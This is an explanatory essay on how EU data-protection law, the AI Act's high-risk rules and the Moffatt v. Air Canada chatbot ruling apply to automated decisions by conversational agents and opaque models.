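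The office could avoid most of the problem by having the agent ask "Do you want to withdraw your claim and stop your payments?" and letting the claimant answer with a button. The result would then depend on her answer. The label would only select the question, so it would probably no longer have what the Court calls a "determining role". Most of a bank agent's actions wouldn't raise the issue, because showing a balance affects a customer far less than refusing a loan. A crisis label that makes a helpline number appear wouldn't raise it either, but one that causes police to be sent would.

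When national law authorises automated decisions, the Court requires measures to minimise errors, correct inaccuracies and prevent discrimination. This legal duty is similar to Wahde and Virgolin's request that researchers minimise the risks of misreading. The duty also covers the possibility that a classifier misreads people of one ethnic origin more often than others.

Article 22 applies whether or not the software is opaque. Three readable if-then rules that refused loans automatically would need the same legal basis as a neural network that did the same.

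### What an explanation has to achieve

Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* notes that the SCHUFA ruling left open how much a company must explain. The Court addressed that question in February 2025 in *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien*, usually called Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment rated her credit standing too low. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by not giving her "meaningful information about the logic involved".

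According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the explanation of an automated decision must enable the person affected to understand and challenge it. Helbing, in *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, summarises this as a requirement to explain the procedure and principles, not to disclose the algorithm. If trade secrets prevent such an explanation, they can be handled in closed proceedings.

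This partly settles Rudin's doubt about whether the explanation has to be accurate. A false account of a decision gives nobody a fair chance to challenge it, so a post hoc explanation that merely sounds plausible should not be enough. But the ruling doesn't require an interpretable model. The unemployment office could tell the claimant that its software classified her message as a request to withdraw, and that the office closes claims on such requests. She could then object that she had only asked a question, without needing to know why the network assigned that label.

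Separating reading from deciding makes this explanation easy to give, because the office's records contain both the label and the rule. A credit score is harder to explain. To challenge it, the customer has to know which facts counted against her and roughly how much, and she may not be able to learn that reliably from an opaque model.

### Sorting documents under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, places extensive duties, including human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Some systems are high-risk because they are regulated products or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas. The listed uses include deciding on public benefits, scoring people's credit and classifying emergency calls.

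Article 6(3) exempts some systems from the high-risk class even though they have a listed use. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) quotes the four conditions, any one of which is enough: the system performs "a narrow procedural task", improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or performs "a preparatory task" for an assessment. Recital 53, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, gives examples of narrow procedural tasks, including turning unstructured data into structured data and sorting incoming documents into categories. An intent classifier does something very similar when it turns a message into an intent and slots. The legislators' exception is therefore close to the one Wahde and Virgolin had proposed for input processing.

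Most conversational agents don't need the exemption, because booking a restaurant or freezing a card at the customer's request isn't a listed use. The exemption matters for an agent like the unemployment office's. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) interprets it narrowly. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for counts as a narrow task, but labelling evidence "useful" or "less useful", or ranking it, does not. Software that performs a preparatory task may give an official general information but not a recommendation on the case.

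A system with a listed use also loses the exemption if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, finances or reliability. Sorting messages by what they request doesn't seem to be profiling, but using the same messages to estimate whether a claimant is likely to commit fraud would be.

The Commission's draft also deals with a weakness in Wahde and Virgolin's word "directly", which would let developers move the whole decision into the classifier. If several components together materially influence a decision about a person, the Commission assesses them as one system, even if one of them would be exempt on its own. So if a label closes a claim, the unemployment office couldn't argue that its classifier only sorts text. A system using the same classifier, with the same error rate, would fall outside the listed use if the label only sent an application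 to the right official.

Adding a person doesn't change the class by itself, as some of the draft's own examples show.

| What the system does | Commission's draft classification |
|---|---|
| Tells a benefits official facts such as the applicant's age | Exempt |
| Answers the official's legal questions about that applicant's case | High-risk |
| Helps a customer complete a credit application | Not a listed use |
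| Transcribes an emergency call and picks out keywords | Not a listed use |
| Flags life-threatening calls in a queue for a human call-taker | High-risk |
| Assesses urgency in chats with an emergency mental-health service | High-risk |

In the emergency examples, picking out the words "chest pain" for a call-taker isn't a listed use, but using them to rate the call as life-threatening is. The mental-health example concerns people contacting an emergency service, so it's less clear whether it covers a consumer chatbot such as Ash, which only shows crisis resources.

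The credit example is more debatable. The Commission's draft allows such an agent to tell customers how particular answers may affect their chances of approval. A wrong reply could persuade someone to give up on a loan she would have got. The agent still isn't high-risk, because it takes no part in the formal assessment, and the draft's test doesn't cover this kind of harm.

Companies apply the exemption themselves. They must document their reasons before releasing a system, and they must register the system in a public EU database. Authorities can review the classification and fine a company that misclassified a system to avoid its duties.

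According to the general part of the draft, the European Commission will treat a system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. A provider should find it easier to show the purpose of an agent with a fixed list of intents than of a general language model with broad instructions.

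Readable systems aren't automatically exempt from the Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, includes expert systems and other symbolic AI in its list of technologies for the bodies that certify high-risk systems. Some simple programs do fall outside the Act's definition of AI, which requires a system to infer how to produce its outputs.

The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026) reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of the year.

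### New dates and a right to an explanation

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| High-risk systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as benefits and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
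| Regulated products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already in use on the relevant date are exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change, so an unemployment office that installed its agent before the relevant date could have until then.

Article 86 of the Act adds a right to an explanation. A person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The right covers decisions based on the output of most kinds of Annex III system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on the person and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. For the closed benefits claim, the label and the rule would probably make up most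 of the explanation. Article 86 doesn't require the organisation to explain the network's inner workings.

Probably no one can use this right yet. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) notes that the Act's general starting date is still 2 August 2026, and the Omnibus didn't postpone Article 86. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, on which Article 86 depends. Until December 2027, people will probably have to rely on the GDPR.

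### A chatbot that only gave information

Air Canada had to pay for what its chatbot told a customer, even though the chatbot made no decision about anyone's refund. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022, on the day their grandmother died. The airline's website chatbot told Moffatt that people who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt booked flights in both directions and applied within a week, but the airline refused the discount. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

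Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal found that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the website, whether on a fixed page or in a chat.

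The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation. Air Canada owed its customer reasonable care but failed to take it, and Moffatt suffered a loss by reasonably relying on the airline's misleading information. The airline was still liable even though its website also had a page with the correct information, because customers have no reason to check one part of a website against another.

The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in fees. The damages should have been $20 higher, because the tribunal made two $10 errors. It added fares of $794.98 and $845.38 to get $1,630.36 instead of $1,640.36, and it made the other error when it calculated the discounted price. Anyone can find the errors because the decision sets out every step, but they still went into the final order.

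Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The reply may well have come from a written script, since the conversation took place shortly before ChatGPT's release. The tribunal didn't need to know, because it treated the chatbot like a web page. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the ruling an incremental development of earlier law on pre-programmed automated tools. It is also a modest precedent, since the tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, as Lerners notes.

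Opacity could still matter in a similar case when a company tries to prove it took reasonable care. A company that uses approved replies can show who wrote each one and when someone last checked it against the policy, while a company whose language model composes its own replies would have to rely on tests and monitoring. But a bank that never updates its approved replies would be in much the same position as Air Canada.

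### Did the law turn against black boxes?

Wahde and Virgolin expected lawmakers to favour transparency, and in the EU they were partly right. The Court of Justice has strengthened the right to an explanation and extended it to companies that claim they only supply an input. Article 86 adds another such right. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. That duty applies regardless of the system's risk class but doesn't require an explanation of how the system works.

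The law does not prohibit black-box models as such. The GDPR restricts automated decisions with serious effects, the AI Act classifies systems mainly by their use, and the Canadian tribunal asked whether the airline had taken care. Whether a program is readable does not settle whether it passes any of these tests. Even Dun & Bradstreet may keep its algorithm secret from customers if it can explain its results well enough. Legislators have also delayed the high-risk duties, which are protections they had already adopted.

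These rules give companies a practical reason to keep decisions in readable steps. An unemployment office could let a language model decide claims if the law authorised it and the office provided the required safeguards, including human review on request. But the office would then have to explain each refusal well enough for the claimant to challenge it. If it had used a written rule, it could give the rule and the facts it applied, but for a language model it would have to show that the model's stated reasons were the real ones, which researchers still can't do reliably.
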